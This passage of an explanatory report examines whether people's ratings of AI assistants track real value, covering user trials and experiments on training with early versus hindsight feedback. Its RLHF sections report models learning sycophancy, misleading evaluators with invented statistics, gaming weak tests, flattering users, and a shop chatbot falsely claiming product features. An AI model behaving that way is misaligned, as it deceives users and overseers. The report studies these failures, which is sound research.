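The group with the higher first ratings also had the better result, and the difference was still detectable after a month. The difference shrank because the control group kept recovering, not because the chatbot group got worse. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. That would still be a benefit. Kahneman and colleagues count how long a feeling lasts, so on their view several weeks of milder distress have value even if both groups end up feeling the same.

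A user could easily overestimate how much the chatbot had helped. After a month, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points among people who used it and 7.26 points among people who didn't. If a user with the average improvement credited all of it to the chatbot, her high rating would correctly indicate that it helped, but she would overestimate its effect almost fourfold.

People in the control group had no chatbot and were rating an app they had used only to answer questions, so their lower recommendation score is hardly surprising. The trial also does not show that the people who gave the chatbot the highest scores recovered the most.

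One early judgment, whether participants reported a sudden insight after the session, did predict recovery. Those who reported one later improved by about four points more than those who didn't, after adjusting for which group they were in. This is some evidence that people can tell straight away when a conversation has helped them, although people who were already recovering may have been more likely to have insights.

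Participants rated the chatbot highly for empathy and trust, even though its designers wanted it to challenge people. Some found its directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. In their comments, users often asked for shorter replies and fewer questions at a time. A liking for long and agreeable answers therefore does not explain the high scores, but the trial had no agreeable chatbot for comparison, and people might have liked one even more.

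About a third of the participants did not complete the distress scale after a week. If people who disliked the chatbot or felt no better were more likely to drop out, the trial overstates the chatbot's benefit. Only the chatbot group saw a personal "recovery score", which may have affected their later answers. Simply writing about the breakup for 20 minutes might also have helped.

The different comparisons may explain why this trial found a benefit when the one by Luettgau and colleagues did not. Menzel and colleagues compared a breakup chatbot with no chatbot and measured distress about the problem people had discussed. Luettgau and colleagues compared personal advice from GPT-4o with a friendly chatbot conversation about hobbies and measured general well-being. The breakup chatbot might do less well against a conversation about hobbies, and GPT-4o's advice might do better against no conversation.

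### Pleasant conversations and loneliness

People who talk to an assistant for company may enjoy it and still end up lonelier. In a trial of French adults, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and lowered life satisfaction. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group enjoyed their conversations and rated them as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did.

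They could have been right about the conversations, but the AI group also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Someone can accurately rate an evening chat as pleasant, but her rating leaves out the chat's main drawback if it replaced dinner with a friend.

In a smaller trial, 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot did not make students lonelier, and it left them in a less negative mood than the journal did. But only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, even though the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners.

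The students' behaviour after the trial was a better guide to loneliness than their mood had been. Those paired with another student were the most likely to keep up the habit, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal, although the chatbot and the journal had the same effect on loneliness.

### Results that people can check soon

The trials only partly support the expectation that people judge an assistant accurately when they can check the result soon and poorly when they can't. The table compares what people reported with what the researchers measured, and lists something users could not observe.

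| Task | What users reported | What researchers measured | What users could not observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 2025 | AI saved 20% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer | How long the same task would have taken without AI |
| Studying | 88% of those who used AI found it helpful | Scores rose by 7.2 points, then 3.9 | How they would have scored without AI |
| Breakup | 7.92 out of 10, against 5.80 | Distress fell further than in the control group | How much they would have recovered anyway |
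| Personal advice | It made them feel no better than advice from a hobby chat | Well-being was the same as after a hobby chat | How they would have felt without a chatbot |
| Company, France | The conversations were pleasant | Loneliness rose | How much company they would otherwise have had |

The largest error about an assistant's effect was in programming, which should be the easiest case because a programmer can run the code and see within minutes whether it works. The programmers had no similarly quick way to check how much time they had saved. It is therefore more useful to ask which results people can check than which tasks they can check, just as it is more useful to sort the qualities of an answer than to sort whole answers.

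The users in all five rows, like the players in the word game, could not see what would have happened without the help. This misleads them less when the assistant's effect is large compared with other influences. In the week after the breakup session, the chatbot accounted for more than half of the average improvement, so people who felt better and credited the chatbot were mostly right. By the end of the month, it accounted for only about a quarter. To judge the effect on loneliness, a person would have to notice a gradual change over four weeks and connect it with conversations she had enjoyed.

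These comparisons between tasks are tentative, because the trials also differed in their assistants, questions and control groups. Researchers could test the explanation more directly within one kind of task. For example, after every ten tasks, they could show half the programmers in a trial their average times with and without AI, adjusted for task difficulty. If those programmers' estimates became accurate while the others' stayed too optimistic, the lack of this comparison would be the likely cause of the error.

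## Experiments that train assistants on early or later ratings

Mistakes in the ratings that developers use to train an assistant affect how it turns out, and can turn a small gap between ratings and experienced value into a large one. The programmers in METR's first trial also misjudged how much AI helped them, but their mistake had no effect on the AI.

### Picking the highest-rated answer

Suppose the first rating of an answer is r = v + a, where v is the answer's value and a is its *appeal*, everything that affects the rating without making the answer more useful. Across the answers an assistant might write to one request, v and a each follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The assistant writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating.

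If value and appeal are independent, the expected value of an answer with rating r is

E(v | r) = r × var(v) / (var(v) + var(a)),

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so its rating is about 2.50. Its expected value is half that, about 1.25. Picking by rating has helped the user, but the winner's rating exaggerates its value by 1.25 points, whereas the rating of a randomly picked answer is right on average.

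When value and appeal are related, the formula becomes

E(v | r) = r × (var(v) + cov(v, a)) / var(r),

where the covariance, cov(v, a), is the correlation between value and appeal multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose value has a standard deviation of 1, appeal has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.75, so that the more appealing answers tend to be worse. The covariance is −1.5, and the variance of the ratings is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, the same as before. The fraction is now −0.25. The best of 16 still has a rating of about 2.50, but its expected value is about −0.62, which is worse than a random pick.

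| Answers to pick from | Gain in rating, either case | Gain in value, independent | Change in value, correlation −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | −0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.89 |

Value rises if var(v) + cov(v, a) is positive and falls if it is negative, where v is an answer's value and a is its appeal. It falls only if appealing answers tend to be worse and appeal varies enough to outweigh the differences in value. At a correlation of −0.75, the standard deviation of appeal must be more than 1.33 times that of value. This can hardly happen when a user asks to convert miles to kilometres, but it can easily happen with a shop's chatbot, which can please a customer by inventing features for the cheapest product. Ratings rise equally in both cases, so a developer who tracks only ratings cannot tell them apart.

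Training can also do more than pick from a fixed set of answers. An assistant may learn to write answers that it would hardly ever have written before and that are more appealing than any of the original 16.

### When preference models favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result that does not assume bell curves. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a preference model.) They study how selecting answers by score changes the frequency of a trait, such as agreeing with a false belief in the user's message. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise, and let U be the answer's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers changes the trait's frequency by N × cov(g, U^(N−1)).

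For example, suppose 30% of an assistant's answers agree with the user's mistake, and their average rank is 0.6, slightly above the middle. The covariance for N = 2 is 0.03, so keeping the higher-ranked of two answers raises agreement from 30% to 36%. If the agreeing answers had an average rank of 0.4 instead, agreement would fall to 24%.

When N is large, only the highest-scoring answers matter. Answers that agree with a mistake can score lower on average than corrections but still get a few of the highest scores. In that case, selection with a small N makes agreement rarer, but selection with a large N makes it more common. Selection has little effect if the assistant almost never agrees with mistakes, because there are few such answers to pick.

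Shapira and colleagues then tested which answers real preference models favour. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available preference models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N answers, agreement became more common on those prompts as N grew and rarer on the rest.

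Preference models therefore favoured the truth more often than not. But the researchers had told the model to agree or to correct, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for answers an assistant writes without such instructions. An average over all prompts, like the one in Anthropic's test of a preference model on Claude's replies, could also hide opposite changes on different prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. They did not test this, but it would matter for thumbs ratings, which nearly always come from the person who asked. They propose lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief by just enough to keep agreement from increasing. A developer would need software that reliably detects agreement, which is hard when users only hint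 at their beliefs.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, found that training models on approval could make people worse at judging answers. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The story models learned from one of two preference models. To imitate a hurried human tester, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

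Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the correct answer from two options in a question about a story, and ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more money for correct decisions.

| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
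|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, preference model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, preference model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become lazier. Those answers supported wrong choices with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed most of the full test set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers became more correct, and wrong ones misled evaluators far less often.

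A later attempt to reproduce part of this work casts doubt on how far its results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story task. The code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to 482 tokens each. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models received none of the story. Because the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly and the preference models could not check its answers, only persuasive writing could raise the score.

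Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only the Arena preference model. They found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. They still think that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

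In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend their choices by pointing out that truncation is common in training software and that real raters also lack the time to check a long text. The first point is weak, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The second is better. The table above is fair evidence of what can happen when raters cannot check an answer, and the corrected experiment suggests that ratings can improve accuracy when raters can check. With the full story available, the preference model could inspect correctness before scoring, which made correctness closer to a search quality.

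### A shop where the customer learns the outcome

Developers could also ask for ratings later, when people know more. Liang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Their method replaces ratings based on the value people expect from an answer with ratings based on its value in hindsight, which does not depend on beliefs the assistant helped to form.

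The main setting is a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The chatbot sees a table of each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or leaves without buying.

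During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulates a customer. It talks to chatbots in two shops, decides what to buy, and chooses the shop whose service it preferred. With *immediate feedback*, it chooses between the shops without learning how the purchase turned out. With *partial hindsight*, it first sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it bought really has 8K resolution. With *oracle hindsight*, it gets full information about the options.

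The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them to train the chatbot with two methods, PPO and DPO. PPO trains a preference model, which scores new answers the chatbot writes during training. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the recorded comparisons. The table gives results for the chatbot built on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. Utility is scored as described earlier, with −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for leaving the shop.

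| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell, as in the example with a correlation of −0.75. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, because no customer's utility can be below −1. The gap was larger with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO lets the chatbot find new ways to get high scores from the preference model. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the researchers replaced the shop with restaurant recommendations or advice about online courses.

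In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the chatbots had learned to write. They took the cheapest product in each scenario, varied what the chatbot's table showed about the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often the chatbot claimed that the product had that feature.

| What the table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training on immediate satisfaction |
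|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three kinds of scenario were equally common, so when the chatbot said the feature was present, the table supported the claim 73% of the time before training and only 39% afterwards. The model's claims had come to depend less on the facts, although estimates of its internal beliefs suggested that it had not become much more confused about them. Nelson's maker of stomach remedies had the same incentive, since customers could not check the claim before buying.

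### How people rated the two chatbots

Liang and colleagues also tried the chatbots on 200 people. Half talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half to a version trained with DPO on partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

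| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

This is one of the few experiments in which the same people rated the same service before and after learning how it had turned out. The chatbot rated higher at first was rated lower afterwards, but the difference of 0.05 between the first ratings is only about a third of its margin of random error. It is therefore safer to conclude that first ratings could not distinguish two chatbots of very different value.

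Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher first ratings also tended to get more utility. Researchers found no such relationship for the other chatbot. If a chatbot describes the products honestly, customers who are satisfied probably have good reason to be.

The experiment centered on facts that customers could not check, so it shows how large the gap can get. A typical gap may be much smaller. Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase with a requirement that somebody else had chosen, so they could not misjudge their own tastes, grow tired of the television, or find out that they had never needed 8K. Later ratings from real buyers would reflect such experiences.

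### Outcomes that a model makes up

The 200 participants learned a true outcome, because the researchers had fixed each product's features in advance. During training, however, the hindsight came from a language model that simulated what happened after the purchase.

A simulation can help even if it contains mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot does not benefit from distorting the facts if the simulator does not see the conversation, because a false claim cannot improve the simulated product. They tested a weaker simulator by having the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, predict the outcomes. Training with PPO then gave a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

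In the selection formula, hindsight replaces appeal with the simulator's error. If that error is independent of value and has a variance of 0.25, picking the highest-rated of 16 answers gains 1.58 in value, compared with 1.25 when appeal had a variance of 1. But a simulator can also make the same mistake repeatedly. One that assumes 40 minutes is enough for every airport connection will give high ratings to itineraries with tight connections, and training will make such itineraries more common even if the assistant never lies.

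Simulators probably make such mistakes more often on some subjects than on others. In a check of the shopping experiment, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios. The language model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time, but it only had to imitate a shopper with one stated requirement, which is easy.

Students are harder to simulate. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports tests in which language models played students with a particular misconception. Feedback aimed at that misconception changed their answers barely more than feedback aimed at a different one. The models tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again. Training a tutor on such students might reward explanations that would leave a real student just as confused.

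Longer chains of events are harder to verify. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a simulator that predicts the wider consequences of an assistant's advice. One test used the decision behind Volkswagen's emissions scandal, with names and dates removed. The predictions led the assistant to warn of legal and reputational damage that its first answer had missed. This is a single case, and even without those details, a language model may draw on what it has read about a famous scandal.

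Even a perfectly accurate simulation can omit information needed to judge an answer. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only a $950 model, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement but scored 770/950, or 0.81, under the researchers' formula. Partial hindsight showed only that the racks adjusted, so training with it did not reward the chatbot for mentioning the cheaper model. Oracle hindsight would have, but it requires a complete table of the alternatives, which nobody has outside an invented shop.

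### Learning from what users do next

A developer could use real reactions instead of the simulator. Users often reply after reading or trying an answer, for instance to report that a program crashed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such messages into a training signal, so nobody has to give a score. Suppose a user asks for yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint together with the original request and recalculate the probability of each token in its earlier answer. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 20% to 2%, the signal for that token is ln(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely next time.

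*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on what users write in ordinary conversations, combined with their longer chat history. A follow-up message can still come before the user knows how well the answer worked. Someone who complains about a paragraph has already read it, but a traveller might write "perfect, thanks" before taking the train the assistant suggested.

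User feedback can contain information that a language model doesn't supply by itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had criticized an answer. Two models tried to improve each answer, with and without seeing the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%.

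These figures probably overstate the benefit of feedback somewhat. Another language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's criticism, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was much better in a second test, where the researchers had planted known errors in good answers. Feedback also raised success rates in that test, from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one.

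Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real cases in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It picked the corrected one in 34% of cases when the larger of two models had written the revisions, and in 54% when the smaller one had. In the test with planted errors, the larger model was also less accurate at judging problems it had needed feedback to fix (72.2%) than problems it could fix alone (87.7%). A language model that simulates user ratings may therefore be least reliable where a real user's comment would be most informative.

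Only some users react, however, and a lack of reaction is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as one the user both liked and had a reason to copy. Suppose users like 60 of 100 answers but copy only 20. A preference model that counts the other 80 as failures will be wrong about 40 of them. It will also learn to prefer code to comforting replies, because people rarely copy the latter.

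*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with thumbs ratings for a chat model in public use. Users often gave no rating when the assistant asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs up to the final answer. A model trained to predict these ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to reward flattery. The developers kept these predictions as one of several scores for ranking answers but stopped training directly on them. OpenAI had similar problems with its GPT-4o update.

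*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses the term *feedback gaming* for behaviour that leads users to give better feedback without making them better off. Collecting ratings later does not rule this out, because an assistant could learn to persuade a buyer that the disappointing television was the best choice available, which would raise her later rating too.

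### Results that arrive late or seldom

Some developers train on outcomes instead of opinions, but these may take months to arrive. Simulated environments can shorten the wait. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains models to run simulated businesses, where a decision about stock can affect profits long afterwards. The researchers restore a business to its state on a particular morning and let the model continue from there four times. All four attempts have the same history and future chance events, so differences in profit come from the model's decisions.

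The model also had to be fairly good at the task before it could learn much from delayed results. If all four attempts in a group fail, a score that records only success or failure gives the model nothing to learn from. With its original instructions, an early version of the model beat a reference run only 4.2% of the time. If beating that run counts as success, about 84% of groups of four would contain no success. A newer model beat it 8.3% of the time, and adding formulas and purchasing advice to its instructions raised the rate to 37.5%. At that rate, only about 15% of groups would contain no success.

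Advertisers often wait weeks for a sale, so they predict it from early behaviour. *DMRL* (2026) describes a system that uses patterns from earlier experiments to estimate long-term reward from short-term signals after a change. A developer of an assistant could similarly learn which reactions in the first two days predict satisfaction after three months. The prediction would be least reliable for a new version that changes how people react. For example, if the new version is only more encouraging, more users may report on the second day that they have started its exercise plan, even if the number still exercising in the third month does not increase.

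For some tasks, developers can run a program against tests or check a proof by computer within minutes and reward the assistant for the result, so they don't need to simulate hindsight or wait for later ratings. Advice about leaving a job can't be checked this way. Where such checks exist, their quality matters as much as their speed. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training with two simple tests rewarded programs that only looked right, while training with the full set of tests made the programs better.

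## Whether a later judgment is a better measure of value

Developers who train an assistant on later ratings assume that those ratings measure an answer's value better than first impressions do. The argument is that a person knows more about an answer after using it than she did on reading it, and that people who know more judge more accurately. Her later judgment should therefore settle how good the answer was.

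Both premises are often true. A cook who has tasted the soup knows whether the recipe works, and what she thought when she first read it no longer matters. But people can use an answer without learning the most important facts, and some of what they do learn can make their judgment worse.

### Harm that the person never notices

Even after using an answer, people can't see what would have happened without it. This misled the programmers in METR's first trial, and perhaps the Claude users who approved of conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs.

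A later judgment of an answer is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a man asks an assistant where to invest £100,000 for his retirement, and it recommends a fund that charges 1.5% a year when a nearly identical one charges 0.3%. If the investments grow by 5% a year before charges, he will have about £281,000 after 30 years, whereas the cheaper fund would have given him about £397,000. He may well still rate the advice 5 out of 5, because his money has almost tripled and he does not know that he could have had £116,000 more.

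He needed a comparison of the two funds, which he could have had on the first day. A table of charges would have corrected both his first rating and his later one.

### How people remember an experience

Even people who notice everything that happens may weigh it badly afterwards. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an experiment in which people watched films, some of them very unpleasant, and reported their feelings throughout. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. People's overall ratings afterwards followed a weighted average of their strongest feeling and their last one, and the film's length had no separate effect.

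In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman reported similar results for patients who had rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* describes the two principles of memory that came out of this work. The length of an experience hardly affects how people remember it (*duration neglect*), but its most intense moment and its ending matter a lot (the *peak-end rule*).

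Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether a milder ending would improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the added interval and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients with the added interval rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 4.9.

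Patients remembered the procedure as slightly better with the extra time, but that time can't have reduced the pain they had already felt. If every moment counts, as in the theory of total utility that Kahneman and colleagues proposed, another minute at a pain of 1.7 makes the procedure slightly worse.

The questionnaire asked about "the total discomfort from the procedure". Relative to their averages, the length of the procedure and the intensity of the pain varied about equally between patients, so a correct total would have depended on both to a similar degree. But ratings correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with pain at the worst moment, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes, and only 0.10 with length. Patients therefore remembered fairly well how much the procedure had hurt, but took little account of how long it had lasted.

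Later ratings of AI answers may not reflect how long the answers took to carry out, which matters most when people take different amounts of time. Someone who followed a dull exercise plan for twelve weeks may rate it about the same as someone who followed an equally dull one for six. A spreadsheet formula takes a second to paste in, so there is little experience to misremember.

A distorted memory can still help predict what people will do. Over about five years, 64% of the patients who ranked their colonoscopy as the least bad of eight unpleasant experiences had another colonoscopy, compared with 45% of those who ranked it worst. The pain they reported during the procedure did not predict who returned. A developer who wants to know whether people will use an assistant again may therefore learn more from their memories of using it than from a perfect record of their feelings at the time.

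People also tend to remember an option more favourably once they have chosen it. They even defend a choice they only believe they made. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap the option a person picked for the one she rejected, and most people don't notice and go on to explain why they preferred it. A woman who left her job on an assistant's advice has a much bigger decision to defend. She may remember the job as worse than it was and rate the advice too highly.

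### Sound advice and bad luck

Knowing how things turned out can make people worse at judging whether advice was good. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a bypass operation that would relieve his chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases.

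The instructions told students to judge the thinking behind each decision, and every student saw both the successful and the failed version, placed far apart in the list. Across seven such pairs, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

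Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to rent a tent for an outdoor wedding lunch. The tent costs £600, the chance of rain is 5%, and a soaked party would be as bad for her as losing £4,000. Going without a tent has an expected cost of £200, so the assistant advises against renting one. She thinks the advice is sensible and rates the answer 4.5. Then it rains, and she changes her rating to 1. The advice was still as good as when she first rated it, and she would be right to follow it again.

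Averaging ratings over many users partly cancels out bad luck. Suppose people who follow the assistant's advice to go without a tent rate it 4.5 if the day is dry and 1 if it rains. People who follow its advice to rent one rate it 3.5 if the day is dry, because they wasted £600, and 5 if it rains. At a 5% chance of rain, the advice to go without averages 4.3 and the advice to rent averages 3.6, so the better advice gets the higher rating.

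At higher risks, the worse advice can get the higher average rating. Going without a tent is bad advice once the chance of rain exceeds 15%, because the expected cost is then more than £600, but it keeps the higher average rating until the chance reaches 20%. If the possible loss were £40,000, as with an uninsured medical bill, advice to save the £600 would be bad at any risk above 1.5%. It could still have the higher average rating up to a risk of 20%, because nobody can rate it lower than 1. A developer who trains on such ratings will encourage advice that usually works but occasionally ruins someone. Recording how much money people lost would avoid this problem, provided there were enough users for the rare losses to show up.

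Marking advice down after a bad result can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey count it as a bias only when the person judging already has all the relevant information the decision maker had. The woman may not know whether the assistant checked the forecast. Suppose assistants that check are wrong on 5% of the days they call safe, assistants that guess are wrong on 30%, and both kinds are equally common. After the rain, her assistant is six times as likely to have guessed as to have checked. If she had seen the forecast herself, she would learn nothing new about the advice from the rain.

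### When an answer changes the person who judges it

Advice can also change what a person values. Suppose a violinist asks whether to keep trying for an orchestra job or retrain as an accountant. An assistant persuades her that security matters most, and she retrains. Ten years later she has a pension, values security highly and calls the advice excellent. If the assistant had persuaded her that music was worth the risk, she might have spent those years among musicians and called that advice excellent too. Her approval can't show which advice was better, even though she would have her facts right in both cases, because she might have approved of either.

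The effect can also lower a rating. A beginner who learns to cook with an assistant's help may look back on its first recipe as crude, partly because the assistant has taught her so much. Researchers could ask people about their priorities before they get any advice, and later judge the result by both their old and new priorities. If the same answer is better by both, the change in priorities doesn't affect the comparison.

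### Whether there is a settled value to find

So far, the argument has assumed that an answer has a definite value to a person, which a rating may or may not measure accurately. Economists and psychologists disagree about how settled people's values are. Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, proposes the *discovered preference hypothesis*. On this view, people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are, and their choices reflect them better as they gain experience and have more at stake. Ratings from experienced users with more at stake would then be more reliable than a new user's hasty first rating.

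In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can contradict the theory of rational choice, and says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found valuations that stayed arbitrary despite experience and higher stakes. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students knew they might have to buy something. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

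The students might have lacked experience with the products, so the researchers next used an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. Some of the 132 participants first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of noise. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds. The effect of the starting number also persisted when the researchers made the noise ten times as long and raised the payments to match, and when people bid against each other.

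These results count against the idea that a little experience and a little money are enough to uncover stable values. People may still discover their preferences over years of practice, but few ask an assistant for the same kind of help often enough, and with enough at stake, to get that practice.

However, not every judgment was arbitrary, since the starting number did not detectably affect how annoying people found the noise compared with other nuisances, such as missing a bus. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers go further and question whether people always know if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant.

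The first value people state may also influence later ones. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played people three different noises and suggested a different price before they valued each one. The values people gave the last noise depended more on the first suggested price than on the most recent one. If the same is true of ratings of AI answers, asking for a first rating could bring the later rating closer to it and hide part of the gap. Researchers could check this by asking some people to rate the answer only after using it.

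### Raters who contradict themselves

Ratings of AI answers can be unstable too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used in training do not express a settled preference. Some are *constructed preferences*, which people form from whatever seems important at that moment. Others are *non-attitudes*, answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion.

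Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored AI replies from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Based on their own reading of each exchange, the researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these percentages don't measure how common either kind is among ratings in general. People in PRISM often scored replies from several models together at the start of a conversation, so the greeting's score may have depended on the replies shown with it.

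Ghafouri and colleagues then examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, and that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of the requests.

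The 18.6% figure appears to overstate the effect of removing those raters. The paper's appendix describes simulated majority votes among five raters at a time. When the raters were drawn only from the more consistent half, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) differed from those of the full group. When they were drawn only from the less consistent half, 11 differed. These add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the published figure probably combines the two comparisons.

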